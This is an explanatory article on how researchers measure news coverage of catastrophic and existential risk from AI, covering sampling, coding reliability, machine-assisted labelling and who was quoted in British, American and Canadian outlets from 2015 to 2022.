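# News coverage of catastrophic risk from AI: what content analyses find and who gets quoted

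## How news coverage of AI risk is measured

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the part that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Since about 2015, the press has published warnings about both, along with rebuttals. Researchers in communication and computer science have tried to determine how common such stories are and whose opinions they include.

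Researchers usually measure news coverage through content analysis. They define a set of texts (the corpus) and written rules for sorting the texts into categories (the codebook). People or programs, called coders, apply the rules, and the results are counted. In principle, a second team using the same corpus and codebook could get the same numbers. But every stage involves a choice, and some of these choices can change the final percentage more than any change in the journalism does.

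### Outlets, dates and search terms

Researchers first choose which outlets and dates to study. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund studied the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They took the 25 most visited English-language news sites, dropped those that require a subscription, and kept 18, among them the BBC, CNN, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. They searched each site for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning" and collected 15,539 articles.

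They then removed 132 articles in other languages, 4,827 duplicates or near-duplicates, and 4,525 pages where the term appeared only outside the body of the article. That left 6,055 articles, or 39 per cent of the search results. Removing duplicates is a judgement call. A story that five sites republish under five headlines is one piece of journalism, but it may reach five sets of readers, so a researcher interested in what the public encounters could defend keeping all five copies.

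Search terms matter just as much. A broad list catches stories that a narrow one would miss, but it also brings in many articles that are unlikely to mention extinction, which lowers the share of coverage about catastrophic risk. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used 41 terms, including "artificial intelligence", "virtual reality", "driverless car" and "weapons system", to search GDELT, a database of online news, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. The search returned 1,218,058 articles. The researchers kept only national news outlets, which left 235,636 articles, and then only outlets with a usable rating of political leaning, which left 163,314. Because of paywalls and dead links, they could download the text of only 42,853.

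Studies of earlier years, by contrast, lean towards papers that charge. Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed that literature and found that its conclusions rest, with very few exceptions, on "quality" print media, and that The New York Times is the dominant source of data in six of the most comprehensive studies, of which they name five. Most studies cover only American or British outlets, though exceptions include work from Austria, Germany and Australia. Researchers use The New York Times mostly for practical reasons. It is in English and has a long, searchable archive, university libraries pay for access to it, and new studies that use it are easy to compare with earlier ones. A better reason is that politicians and other journalists read the paper, so its choices may influence people who don't read it.

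A study of a single newspaper leaves out the sources where most people get their news, and a trend in its coverage can reflect the work of a few desks. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and Hekman of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years, in which one reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200. Newer corpora also have gaps. Ryazanov and colleagues' corpus excludes The New York Times and The Washington Post because both charge for access. Allaham and colleagues' corpus is 43 per cent American and has nothing from Latin America. Two studies of AI news from the same month can therefore draw on almost entirely different newspapers.

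### Risk, frame and tone

After assembling the corpus, the researcher writes a codebook, which turns a loose idea into a question that a coder can answer about a given article. For example, coders who are asked "Does this article mention catastrophic risk?" need a rule for what counts. The rule has to exclude a publisher calling AI an existential threat to local newspapers, and it has to settle many other unclear cases.

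How much coverage of catastrophic risk a study finds depends partly on how it defines its categories. Allaham and colleagues defined existential risk as the extinction of humanity or the collapse of civilisation due to AI, and they included loss of control in that category. But they put chatbots that help someone build a chemical or biological weapon under "content safety", along with hate speech and pornography. An article about an AI-assisted pandemic could therefore fall outside their existential category even though it is about catastrophic risk, so their figure for that category is best read as covering only part of catastrophic risk.

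Many codebooks also cover frames. A frame is the angle a story takes by selecting some aspects of an issue. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Hasegawa Smith and colleagues, 2025) follows the communication scholar Robert Entman, for whom a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. If a company released a model that was very good at breaking into computers, two reporters could frame the same facts differently. One could write about a race with China, in which the problem is falling behind and the remedy is investment. The other could write about a reckless release, in which the cause is commercial haste and the remedy is compulsory testing.

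Valence, the positive or negative tone of a text, is also separate from whether the text discusses catastrophic risk. A report on layoffs at a call centre is negative but doesn't mention catastrophic risk, while an admiring profile of a scientist who expects AI to end the human race is positive even though it is mostly about that risk. Studies often find that AI coverage has become more negative, but this alone doesn't show that the press is writing more about catastrophe.

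### Who counts as a source

A source is a person or organisation that a news story quotes, paraphrases or cites, not one it merely names. If an article mentions a company's founder in passing but quotes only a rival, a program that searches for names will still count the founder. Counting attributed statements therefore comes closer to measuring who gets to speak than counting names, which measures fame.

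News articles can attribute information to a source without quoting it directly. In *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing*, Vincent, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their coders a definition that includes paraphrase, leaked documents, anonymous officials and unnamed groups ("people familiar with" a matter). They found 557 sourced statements in 34 ordinary news articles, more than 16 per article. They then asked six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, to find the same statements. The models missed some of them and had trouble telling one type of source from another. This is a reason to check a sample by hand whenever a machine is used to count who speaks in the news.

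Studies of AI news usually record where a source works. An industry source works for a company that makes or sells technology, including AI laboratories. An invested source helps develop or sell the product under discussion. For example, a university professor who praises a diagnostic system she helped build is an invested source but not an industry source.

Content analyses need to code a source's view of AI companies separately from their view of catastrophic risk, because a single category for "critics" combines people with opposing views. An industry critic objects to the conduct or claims of AI companies, while a risk sceptic doubts that AI poses a serious catastrophic risk. A campaigner who believes the laboratories may kill everyone is only an industry critic, and a laboratory's chief scientist who thinks extinction is science fiction is only a risk sceptic. A sociologist who regards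 talk of extinction as a sales pitch is both, and a chief executive who warns of extinction while raising money is neither.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 100 quotations and a coder files 30 of them under "critics": 14 from campaigners of the first kind, 10 from scientists who dismiss the danger and 6 from people like the sociologist. A reader told that critics got 30 per cent of the quotations may well assume that all of those quotations push back against the extinction warnings. Only 16 do, and the other 14 come from campaigners who issue the warnings. False balance means presenting two views as equally supported among experts when they are not. Even a correct tally cannot establish it without separate evidence of what experts believe.

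### Agreement between coders

Before anyone trusts the counts, two or more coders label the same articles independently. Inter-coder reliability is how far they agree beyond what chance would produce, and the field's standard measure of it is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed among the coders, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the labels had nothing to do with the articles. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

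*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with two coders and ten items. For news coverage of AI, the items could be articles, and the coders could judge whether each one mentions catastrophic risk.

| Article | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
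| Coder B | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The coders disagree on articles 1, 3, 6 and 9, so Dₒ is 4/10, or 0.4. Between them they gave 20 answers, 14 no and 6 yes. Dₑ is the chance that two of those answers drawn at random would differ, which is (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, so the coders' 60 per cent agreement is barely better than chance.

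The correction for chance lowers the score most when a category is rare, as catastrophic risk often is. In another invented example, two coders read 100 articles: both answer no for 94, both answer yes for 2, and they split on 4. They agree 96 per cent of the time, but alpha is only 0.48, because two people who answered no to almost everything would agree almost always by chance. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. Some use a related statistic, Cohen's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often each coder uses each category. Kunjar and colleagues accept a kappa above 0.6 as reasonably reliable, so a study can meet their standard and still fall short of the one commonly used for alpha.

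Tone is hard to code reliably. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), an analysis of news about that year's measles outbreak in Bangladesh, two coders sorted 153 items into positive, neutral and negative and reached a kappa of only 0.37. They disagreed mostly about whether headlines about the official response were neutral or positive. When the researchers merged the three categories into two, kappa rose to 0.78.

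A measure is valid if it captures the intended concept and nothing else. High agreement between coders doesn't guarantee this, because they can consistently apply a bad rule. For example, two coders could reach an alpha of 1 (perfect agreement) using a codebook that classifies threats to local newspapers as existential risk.

### One corpus, several percentages

How much of the coverage is about catastrophic risk depends on what researchers count. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 articles about AI, of which 400 report at least one risk. Those 400 articles contain 1,000 separate statements about risk, and 100 of those statements are about catastrophic risk. These appear in 80 articles, 20 of which are centred on catastrophic risk.

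| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Articles centred on catastrophic risk, among all AI articles | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Articles that mention it, among all AI articles | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Statements about it, among all statements of risk | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Articles that mention it, among articles that report any risk | 80 / 400 | 20% |

All four figures are correct, though the largest is ten times the smallest. The first is closer to the share of their output that newsrooms devote to catastrophic risk from AI. The second is useful for judging how often a reader of AI news comes across the idea. The last two show how it ranks among the dangers that reporters write about.

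In the study by Allaham and colleagues, the share of coverage about existential risk depends on what is counted. Their main figure is 7.24 per cent of the 16,312 articles in which their language model found at least one negative impact of AI. Those articles contained 47,731 statements of negative impact, of which 1,647, or 3.45 per cent, concerned existential risk. As a share of all 42,853 AI articles in the corpus, the article figure is about 2.8 per cent, so critics could accurately cite the study to argue that coverage is either too alarmist or too complacent.

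A group's share of news sources also depends on how they are counted. In a hypothetical sample of 50 articles containing 100 quotations from 50 people, 10 of those people work in industry. They supply 60 of the quotations and appear in 40 of the articles. Industry then accounts for 20 per cent of the unique sources and 60 per cent of the quotations, and is quoted in 80 per cent of the articles. Counting unique sources shows how many different people reporters consult, but not how often they quote the same person.

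### Hand coding and its substitutes

Two people can carefully code a few hundred articles, but many corpora contain thousands, so researchers often automate part of the coding. The simplest method is to count every article that contains a word from a list, such as "extinction" or "superintelligence". Anyone can inspect the list and repeat the count. But the method also counts an article about the extinction of woolly mammoths that mentions machine learning, and it scores "few engineers fear extinction" the same as "engineers fear extinction".

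A topic model groups articles whose vocabulary overlaps, without using preset categories. The researcher then inspects each group's typical words and gives it a name. The result is usually a list of subjects. Ryazanov and colleagues criticize the study by Nguyen and Hekman for this, because its "frames" carried labels such as "AI & Healthcare". A warning of extinction and a dismissal of that warning share most of their words, so they are likely to end up in the same topic. Ryazanov and colleagues instead used a parser that labels the roles in a sentence. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", it marks a warning and labels the artists as the speaker. Linguists call such a pattern a semantic frame, which is different from a news frame.

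Generative language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, can work from the codebook alone. The researcher puts the rules and the article into a prompt and asks for a label. Piper and Pearman's later count of catastrophic risk also relies on a language model. In November 2025 Kunjar and colleagues compared this approach with older classifiers, which learn from hand-coded examples, on American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. As in studies of AI coverage, the tasks were to decide whether an article is really about the issue and then mark which of seven frames it contains. The older classifiers were naive Bayes, which treats words as independent of one another, and the neural networks BERT and DeBERTa, which take context into account. The scores below are kappas. The human rows compare the two coders with each other, and the machine rows compare each program with the first coder's final labels.

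| Coder | Relevance | Frames |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, first round | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Humans, second round | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| BERT | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| DeBERTa | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained on the task | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

A decades-old word-counting technique filtered out irrelevant articles better than any of the three generative models tested. The generative models identified frames better than the other programs did, but every program scored below the human coders' second round. Kunjar and colleagues conclude that human validation remains necessary. That seems right, though the comparison favours the humans, because the two coders had written the codebook together and discussed their disagreements before the second round. Claude's score of 0.63 is no worse than the 0.57 they reached before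 that discussion. Newer models have since overtaken all three generative models, but the pattern across frames may last longer. Claude scored 0.95 on racial disparities and the disease's stigmatising name, but only 0.42 on epidemic preparedness, where the human coders had also struggled at first.

Existential risk seems to be one of the easier categories to find. Allaham and colleagues had two human coders label 1,060 statements of impact, with an alpha of 0.97, and compared GPT-4o's labels with theirs. GPT-4o identified 95 per cent of the 38 statements that the humans had marked as existential. Only 75 per cent of its own existential labels were correct, however, so it must have applied the label to about 48 statements, 36 of them correctly. If the same error rates held across the corpus, the count of 1,647 existential statements would fall to about 1,300, though this correction is rough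 because it rests on 38 cases. The published prompt defines existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, apparently through a copying error, but GPT-4o's labels seem to have followed the category's name instead.

Some studies report better scores. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, found that the best cheap models agreed with the reference labels on 97 to 99 per cent of a set of 1,000 short posts, at a cost of a few dollars per 50,000 posts. But language models wrote the posts, and a post entered the set only if three leading models agreed on its label, which excluded the ambiguous cases that trouble human coders. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained*, a model reached a kappa of 0.89 on the stance of real measles news, measured against labels that a third analyst had settled. It still missed about 17 per cent of the blame, and a larger corpus does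 not correct an error that always runs in one direction.

How much such errors matter depends on what the researcher does with the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even with the best models, about 31 per cent of the conclusions were wrong, most often because the machine labels missed a real difference. Frame classification was among the worst tasks, with error rates above 65 per cent in some set-ups. The wording of the prompt explained almost none of the variation in the risk of error. One hundred human labels alone protected better against false discoveries than 100,000 machine labels did. Machine labels preserved large differences more reliably than small ones, and error rates approached 70 per cent for results near the usual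 threshold of statistical significance. That would include a study that used machine labels to show that one group of newspapers mentions extinction slightly more than another, if the gap only just passed the significance test.

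## 2015 to 2017: existential risk becomes a newspaper subject

The phrase "existential risk" appeared in British newspaper stories about AI several years before 2015, though not often. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a short press history for the University of Nottingham, Nerlich (2023) searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for the phrase together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search returned more than 2,000 English-language articles going back to 2005. She narrowed these to about 200 from UK newspapers and read them to find turning points in the coverage. The earliest of these, from October 2007, was about a BBC television series whose guests included the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Of the two, only Bostrom continued to appear in her corpus.

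The next turning point came in 2012, when Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. AI was one of four threats on the centre's list, along with climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. Some tabloids nicknamed it the centre for Terminator studies, after the 1984 film about a war between people and self-aware machines. But the worries Rees described to The Sunday Times in November 2012 were environmental damage, pandemics and breakdowns in computer networks.

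AI moved to the front of the list in 2014. In May, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of the film *Transcendence* to argue in The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed it as a study of AI's future and the risks it may pose to human civilisation. The book centres on the "intelligence explosion", in which machines much cleverer than people begin to design machines of their own. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Shermer, in *Apocalypse A.I.*, sets this remark beside Hawking's warning to the BBC that full AI could end the human race. By December, the World Economic Forum,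 in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), was crediting Hawking, Musk and Bostrom's book with setting the media "buzzing".

Two open letters followed in 2015, both from the Future of Life Institute, a charity whose president, the physicist Max Tegmark, had co-written the Independent article. The January letter called for research to keep AI robust and beneficial, and the July letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Neither mentioned human extinction, but later accounts tend to describe the weapons letter as if it had. Crépel and Cardon (2022), in the English abstract of *Robots vs algorithmes*, describe a 2015 letter signed by Musk, Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky as a warning of existential risk, and the signatories suggest they mean the weapons letter. Nerlich writes that 2015 "began" with the weapons letter, though the report she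 cites is from August, and she goes straight on to Hawking's remark about the end of the human race. The confusion is understandable because the same famous people made both arguments within a few months. But a coder who automatically counts articles about banning armed drones as articles about extinction will find a surge of existential risk coverage in the summer of 2015 that is partly coverage of autonomous weapons.

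The British press mentioned Musk more often from 2015 onwards. In July 2017 The Independent quoted him calling AI a fundamental existential risk for civilisation, and a month later he and 115 other specialists again called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The Guardian reported that appeal and noted that many people thought AI's destructive potential was still distant. In Nerlich's wider set of 2,000 articles, interest rose clearly from around 2017.

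Her corpus is useful for dating the arrival of the phrase "existential risk", but it can't show how common the phrase was in AI coverage, because she did not compare the 200 articles with all British AI news. Her search also missed stories that spoke of "human extinction" or "the end of the human race" without using the term. The term is used mainly by a small circle of academics, including Bostrom and those at the Cambridge centre, so it is unsurprising that their names appear in the results.

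### Astronomers, philosophers and a car maker

Most of these early sources had made their names outside AI. Rees is an astronomer, Hawking was a theoretical physicist, Bostrom is a philosopher and Musk is an entrepreneur. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) followed such warnings in the press from 2014 to 2018 and called the people who gave them "expanding experts", whose expertise in other fields was undeniable but whose knowledge of AI was questionable. Galanos also traced their influence into government documents in the EU, the UK and the US, and found that AI experts were absent from the debate overall.

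The criticism fits Hawking and Musk better than it fits Rees and Bostrom. Rees had published a book on threats to human survival in 2003, and Bostrom had been writing about existential risk from AI for at least as long. Whether people could control a machine much cleverer than themselves is only partly a question about programming, so a specialist in image recognition wouldn't obviously have been a better person to ask. The coverage also included some AI researchers. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, was one of Hawking's co-authors in The Independent. In January 2015 the AI researcher Nigel Shadbolt argued in The Guardian that quite simple programs could become an existential risk if they ran at a large enough scale, just as Ebola does harm without thinking.

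People who took the danger seriously also disliked the choice of sources. In *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, published on the Future of Life Institute's website, Krakovna (2015) complained that the media focused "relentlessly" on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. She pointed readers to the blogger Scott Alexander's list of eminent AI researchers with strong views on extreme risk or on the imminent arrival of superhuman AI. The list shows that reporters could have found a worried computer scientist to quote, but not how common such views were, because Alexander included only researchers who had expressed them.

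Musk gave one of the loudest warnings about AI in 2015 while also belonging to the industry, which makes it hard to divide sources into worried outsiders and industry optimists. Industry sources dominate AI news only in studies of later years, but Musk was already an industry source, as head of Tesla, when he gave his first warnings. In 2015 FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported that he had given $7 million to researchers studying the risks of AI. That December he and others announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory with a promised $1 billion.

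For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly about how they understood their field, its promises and its funding. They worried that hype could damage their research by making people expect or fear too much. Many also admitted that they sometimes exaggerated slightly to win funds.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

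The best numerical evidence for these years comes from one newspaper. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) collected all of the more than 3 million articles that The New York Times published between January 1986 and mid-2016. They split the articles into paragraphs because a sentence is often too short to make its subject clear, and a rater can miss the relevant passage in a whole article. They kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

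Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each paragraph. They scored its relevance to AI and its attitude to AI's future on five-point scales, then marked which hopes or concerns from a fixed list it contained. The researchers dropped paragraphs with low relevance scores and grouped the rest by article and year.

AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Both kinds increased after 2009, so the coverage did not become gloomy as it grew.

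An article counted as optimistic if its average score was at all above the midpoint, so a single mildly hopeful rating could be enough to tip a short item. The workers agreed 70 per cent of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic. Because far more texts were optimistic than pessimistic, chance alone would produce 56 to 62 per cent agreement, which puts alpha at only about 0.2 to 0.3 by a rough estimate. Errors in individual ratings partly cancel out across thousands of paragraphs, so the broad finding that optimism prevailed may well hold, but the exact ratio is less reliable.

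Fear of losing control of AI became more common. As a share of AI articles, it more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. The count behind that rise is small, however: 231 mentions in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year on average. Fast and Horvitz also accepted a concern if just one of the three workers ticked it. They had tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI:

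| Votes required | Share of labels that were correct | Share of true cases kept |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

"True cases" here are only those that at least one worker spotted, so the real number of misses is unknown. If the one-vote rule were as accurate for loss of control, roughly 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. A steady error rate would not by itself produce a rise, but a change in subject matter might. The definition gave the workers "Skynet" (the machine enemy in *The Terminator*) and the 2015 film *Ex Machina* as examples, so a paragraph from a film review could count as a fear about AI. The category also covers only part of catastrophic risk, because the researchers separately coded harm from a "singularity", including the killing or replacement of humans.

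The New York Times, at least, reported a version of the warning from AI scientists before it reported one from celebrities such as Hawking and Musk, so the rise did not begin with them. One of the study's examples is a 2009 report on computer scientists who, alarmed by progress in their field, debated limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. They had met at Asilomar in California on a panel that Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had co-chaired. By 2015 the newspaper was explaining why "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" were worried.

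Fast and Horvitz treated the newspaper as a proxy for public opinion and checked one trend, fear of losing control, against Reddit. They trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned AI, where the fear followed a similar path. This is some support for this one trend among people who post on Reddit, but it doesn't show what other newspapers printed, and the corpus stops before 2017.

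### Was it mostly Terminator imagery?

Many computer scientists and technologists in industry privately describe news coverage of AI as relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots", according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The institute accepts that some articles carry a still from a *Terminator* film.

The study that best supports the complaint covers 2014, the year before the open letters. For *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, a master's project at the University of Alberta, Jones (2015) searched the websites of The New York Times, The Guardian, The Sydney Morning Herald and The Toronto Star for "artificial intelligence" and gathered 340 articles. After removing duplicates, unsuitable items and articles with little to say on the subject, he analyzed the 105 he judged "content rich",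 meaning that they argued at length about AI's possible good or bad outcomes. Only nine of these came from The Toronto Star.

Jones struggled to find an article without a reference to a film, in the text or an attached photograph. *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Matrix* and *Her* all appear, and he found no favourable fictional example. A researcher who hoped to build something like HAL, the computer in *2001*, had to add that his version wouldn't kill people. The headlines were often dark too, such as "Beware killer robots" and "Our machine masters".

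He gave no count of any of this, though, and he combined text with photographs, so he treated a passing joke about HAL the same as a large picture of a metal skull. He also had no second coder. He excluded articles that did not discuss AI's consequences at length, so his 105 don't represent AI news as a whole. The most common frame among them was competition, not fiction, and it covered war, lost jobs, rivalry with China and the power of companies such as Google. The article headlined "Beware killer robots" was about whether armies could program autonomous weapons to obey the rules of war. Jones concludes, without having studied any readers, that such coverage pushes them towards an anti-technology view.

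Alarm looks much less common in a larger corpus. Crépel and Cardon collected 29,342 articles about AI and algorithms, published between 2015 and 2019 by 47 American and British news sources. They labelled 2,000 headlines by hand and trained a program to pick out headlines critical of a computer system. "Robots put jobs at risk" counted, but a headline about AI transforming the work of lawyers did not. The program marked 2,091 articles, or 7.1 per cent, as critical.

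Among these, the largest group, at 22 per cent, concerned the algorithms behind sites such as Facebook and YouTube. Another 18 per cent concerned the future of AI, including warnings of extinction. Job losses accounted for 14 per cent and killer robots for 11 per cent. The future-of-AI group therefore made up about 1.3 per cent of the whole corpus, and it also included milder fears, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction of a "useless class" of people. This figure is based on headlines, so an article with a neutral headline could discuss extinction at length and be left out of the critical group. Crépel and Cardon do not claim that their corpus is representative.

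They also mapped the most frequent terms in the critical articles. Films, games and fictional characters supplied only about 1 per cent of these terms, but each term counted once, so "Terminator" could have appeared in hundreds of articles without raising that share. Articles about robots tended to name "humans" in general as the victims, use verbs such as "destroy" and "enslave", and set the danger decades or centuries ahead. Articles about algorithms were more likely to name particular groups, such as women, children or black patients, and to cover discrimination and privacy.

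So the complaint is partly accurate for long articles about AI's future in 2014, and for some headlines. It is wrong about The New York Times, whose coverage was mostly hopeful, and American and British headlines from 2015 to 2019 give it little support. Tabloids may have been worse. The Express website warned in April 2016 that AI could destroy humanity "within decades", and neither Jones nor Fast and Horvitz included a tabloid. None of the three studies counted pictures, so it is unknown how often an otherwise sober article ran with an image from *Terminator*.

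## 2018 to mid-2022: industry is the largest source

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute factsheet by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, analysed 760 articles about AI that six mainstream British outlets published over eight months. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles concerned a new industry product, announcement or initiative. The products included smartphones, running shoes, sex robots and brain preservation. The outlets also regularly covered promotional events, start-ups, buyouts and conferences.

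In AI news as a whole, industry supplied 33 per cent of the unique sources, more than any other group. Most of these were chief executives or other senior managers. Academics made up about 17 per cent, and industry sources outnumbered government ones by six to one.

Industry made up 33 per cent of unique sources, but the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), reported this as a third of articles being "based on industry sources", which is a different measure. The share of articles based on industry sources was probably higher than a third, since well over half the articles were about industry's own products and plans.

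Brennen and Nielsen objected more to how reporters handled executives' claims than to the number of executives in the coverage. Reporters presented AI as a competent answer to problems as different as cancer, renewable energy and coffee delivery, and seldom asked whether something else might work better. They also treated AI mainly as a private commercial matter, with little role for governments. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, left-leaning outlets emphasised discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy, and neither specialised in catastrophic risk.

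Catastrophic risk may still have come up, because about 90 of the articles (12 per cent) mentioned Elon Musk. But the count doesn't separate coverage of his warnings from news about his businesses.

### Business sources in American newspapers

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found at least one business source in 64.7 per cent of the articles it examined, a scientist in 29.1 per cent and another kind of expert, such as an ethicist, in 23.6 per cent. The business figure looks much higher than the British one, but the whole gap could exist because Chuan, Tsai and Cho counted articles while the British researchers counted people.

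The sample also comes mostly from one newspaper and from the last few years of the period. Chuan and colleagues searched USA Today, The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and The Washington Post for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to September 2018. They then drew 399 articles at random, in proportion to each newspaper's and each year's output. The New York Times had published 1,475 of the roughly 2,200 articles they found, so it dominates the sample. (They give the total as 2,485, but their figures for the five newspapers add up to 2,211. The difference equals the figure for the Los Angeles Times, which they may have added twice.) Of the 399 articles, 332 date from 2016 or later. Scientists were more common as sources between 2009 and 2012, but only 25 of the sampled articles come from those years.

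About 53 per cent of the articles mentioned at least one benefit of AI, and 48 per cent mentioned at least one risk. The coders also rated how specifically each article discussed these benefits and risks, on a three-point scale. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and technical shortcomings all scored higher than any benefit. Threats to human existence, runaway machines and unforeseeable risks scored low.

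Readers of these newspapers were therefore likely to see existential risk mentioned only in passing, with little about how it might happen. Reporters are partly responsible for that vagueness, but the subject is also hard to report concretely. They can give the date and victims of a privacy breach, but they can only write about extinction before it happens. Crépel and Cardon found similar vagueness in articles about robots.

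The coders' average agreement was 0.8, measured with a formula Perreault and Leigh published in 1989 rather than with Krippendorff's alpha. The formula assumes that coders who guess will choose every category equally often, so on a yes-or-no question, two coders who agree on 82 per cent of articles score 0.8 even if nearly all their answers are "no". This matters little for a common category such as economic benefits, but for a rare one such as existential threats, the score could hide agreement barely better than chance.

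### Researchers as experts and promoters

Studies that sort sources by employer count professors and companies separately, which was often misleading in Canada. For the report *Training the News*, also published in French as *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues (2022) collected 7,244 articles about AI published from 2012 to 2021 in La Presse, Le Devoir, The Globe and Mail, the Toronto Star and Maclean's. They used a program to count the names in the articles and interviewed 14 journalists. Politicians and technology magnates such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg came up most, followed by computer scientists, one of them especially often.

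| Name | Occupation in the period | Mentions | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist, co-founder of Element AI | 491 | 344 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Computer scientist, also at Google | 190 | 117 |
| Stephen Hawking | Physicist | 71 | 63 |
| Jean-François Gagné | Co-founder of Element AI | 65 | 32 |
| Joëlle Pineau | Computer scientist, also at Facebook | 48 | 30 |
| Yann LeCun | Computer scientist at Facebook | 24 | 15 |
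| Yves Gingras | Historian and sociologist of science | 8 | 7 |

The Terminator, for comparison, had 79 mentions. These are counts of names, not quotations, and the 344 articles that name Bengio are less than 5 per cent of the corpus. Dandurand and colleagues cite earlier research that found his name in 93 per cent of La Presse's articles about AI. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own count unless the earlier research used a far narrower selection of articles.

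Most of the scientists in the table had a stake in the technology's success. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and the scientific director of Mila, a research institute. He had co-founded Element AI with Gagné in 2016, and became a consultant to ServiceNow, the American firm that bought it in 2020. Pineau divided her time between McGill University and Facebook's laboratory in Montreal. Bengio, Hinton and Pineau had all held advisory or decision-making posts at CIFAR, which distributed federal research money to laboratories including theirs.

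Early in the pandemic, Bengio gave a series of media interviews to promote a COVID-19 contact-tracing app that Mila had built. He told the Montreal Gazette that political leaders had to get involved, because the app would achieve little unless about half the population downloaded it. A coder who classified sources by university post would count him as an independent academic in that interview, even though he had a stake in the app.

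The journalists had practical reasons for relying on such people. One asked who could be better placed to talk about AI than the person making it. Another, a freelancer, said that even a reporter who was very good at mathematics would struggle to stay critical in front of someone like Bengio, who explained the subject well and knew far more about it. Newspapers also treated AI largely as a business story, with nearly 45 per cent of the French-language articles running in the business pages. None of the 14 journalists had questioned the close ties between universities, companies and government on democratic grounds.

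Canadian newspapers reported scandals, including one over the facial recognition company Clearview AI, but the stories faded quickly. The journal article *Freezing out* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) called AI a "cold controversy" in the established press.

The Canadian team also concluded that critical voices were nearly absent, but it is unclear who counts as one. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), an article for general readers, names Hawking as the most-cited critical voice. He is an odd choice if the term means someone who objects to how AI companies behave, since his most famous remark about AI was that it could end the human race. If warning of extinction is enough, Canadian newspapers had a very prominent critical voice in Musk, who had said much the same and whose name came up more often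 than Bengio's.

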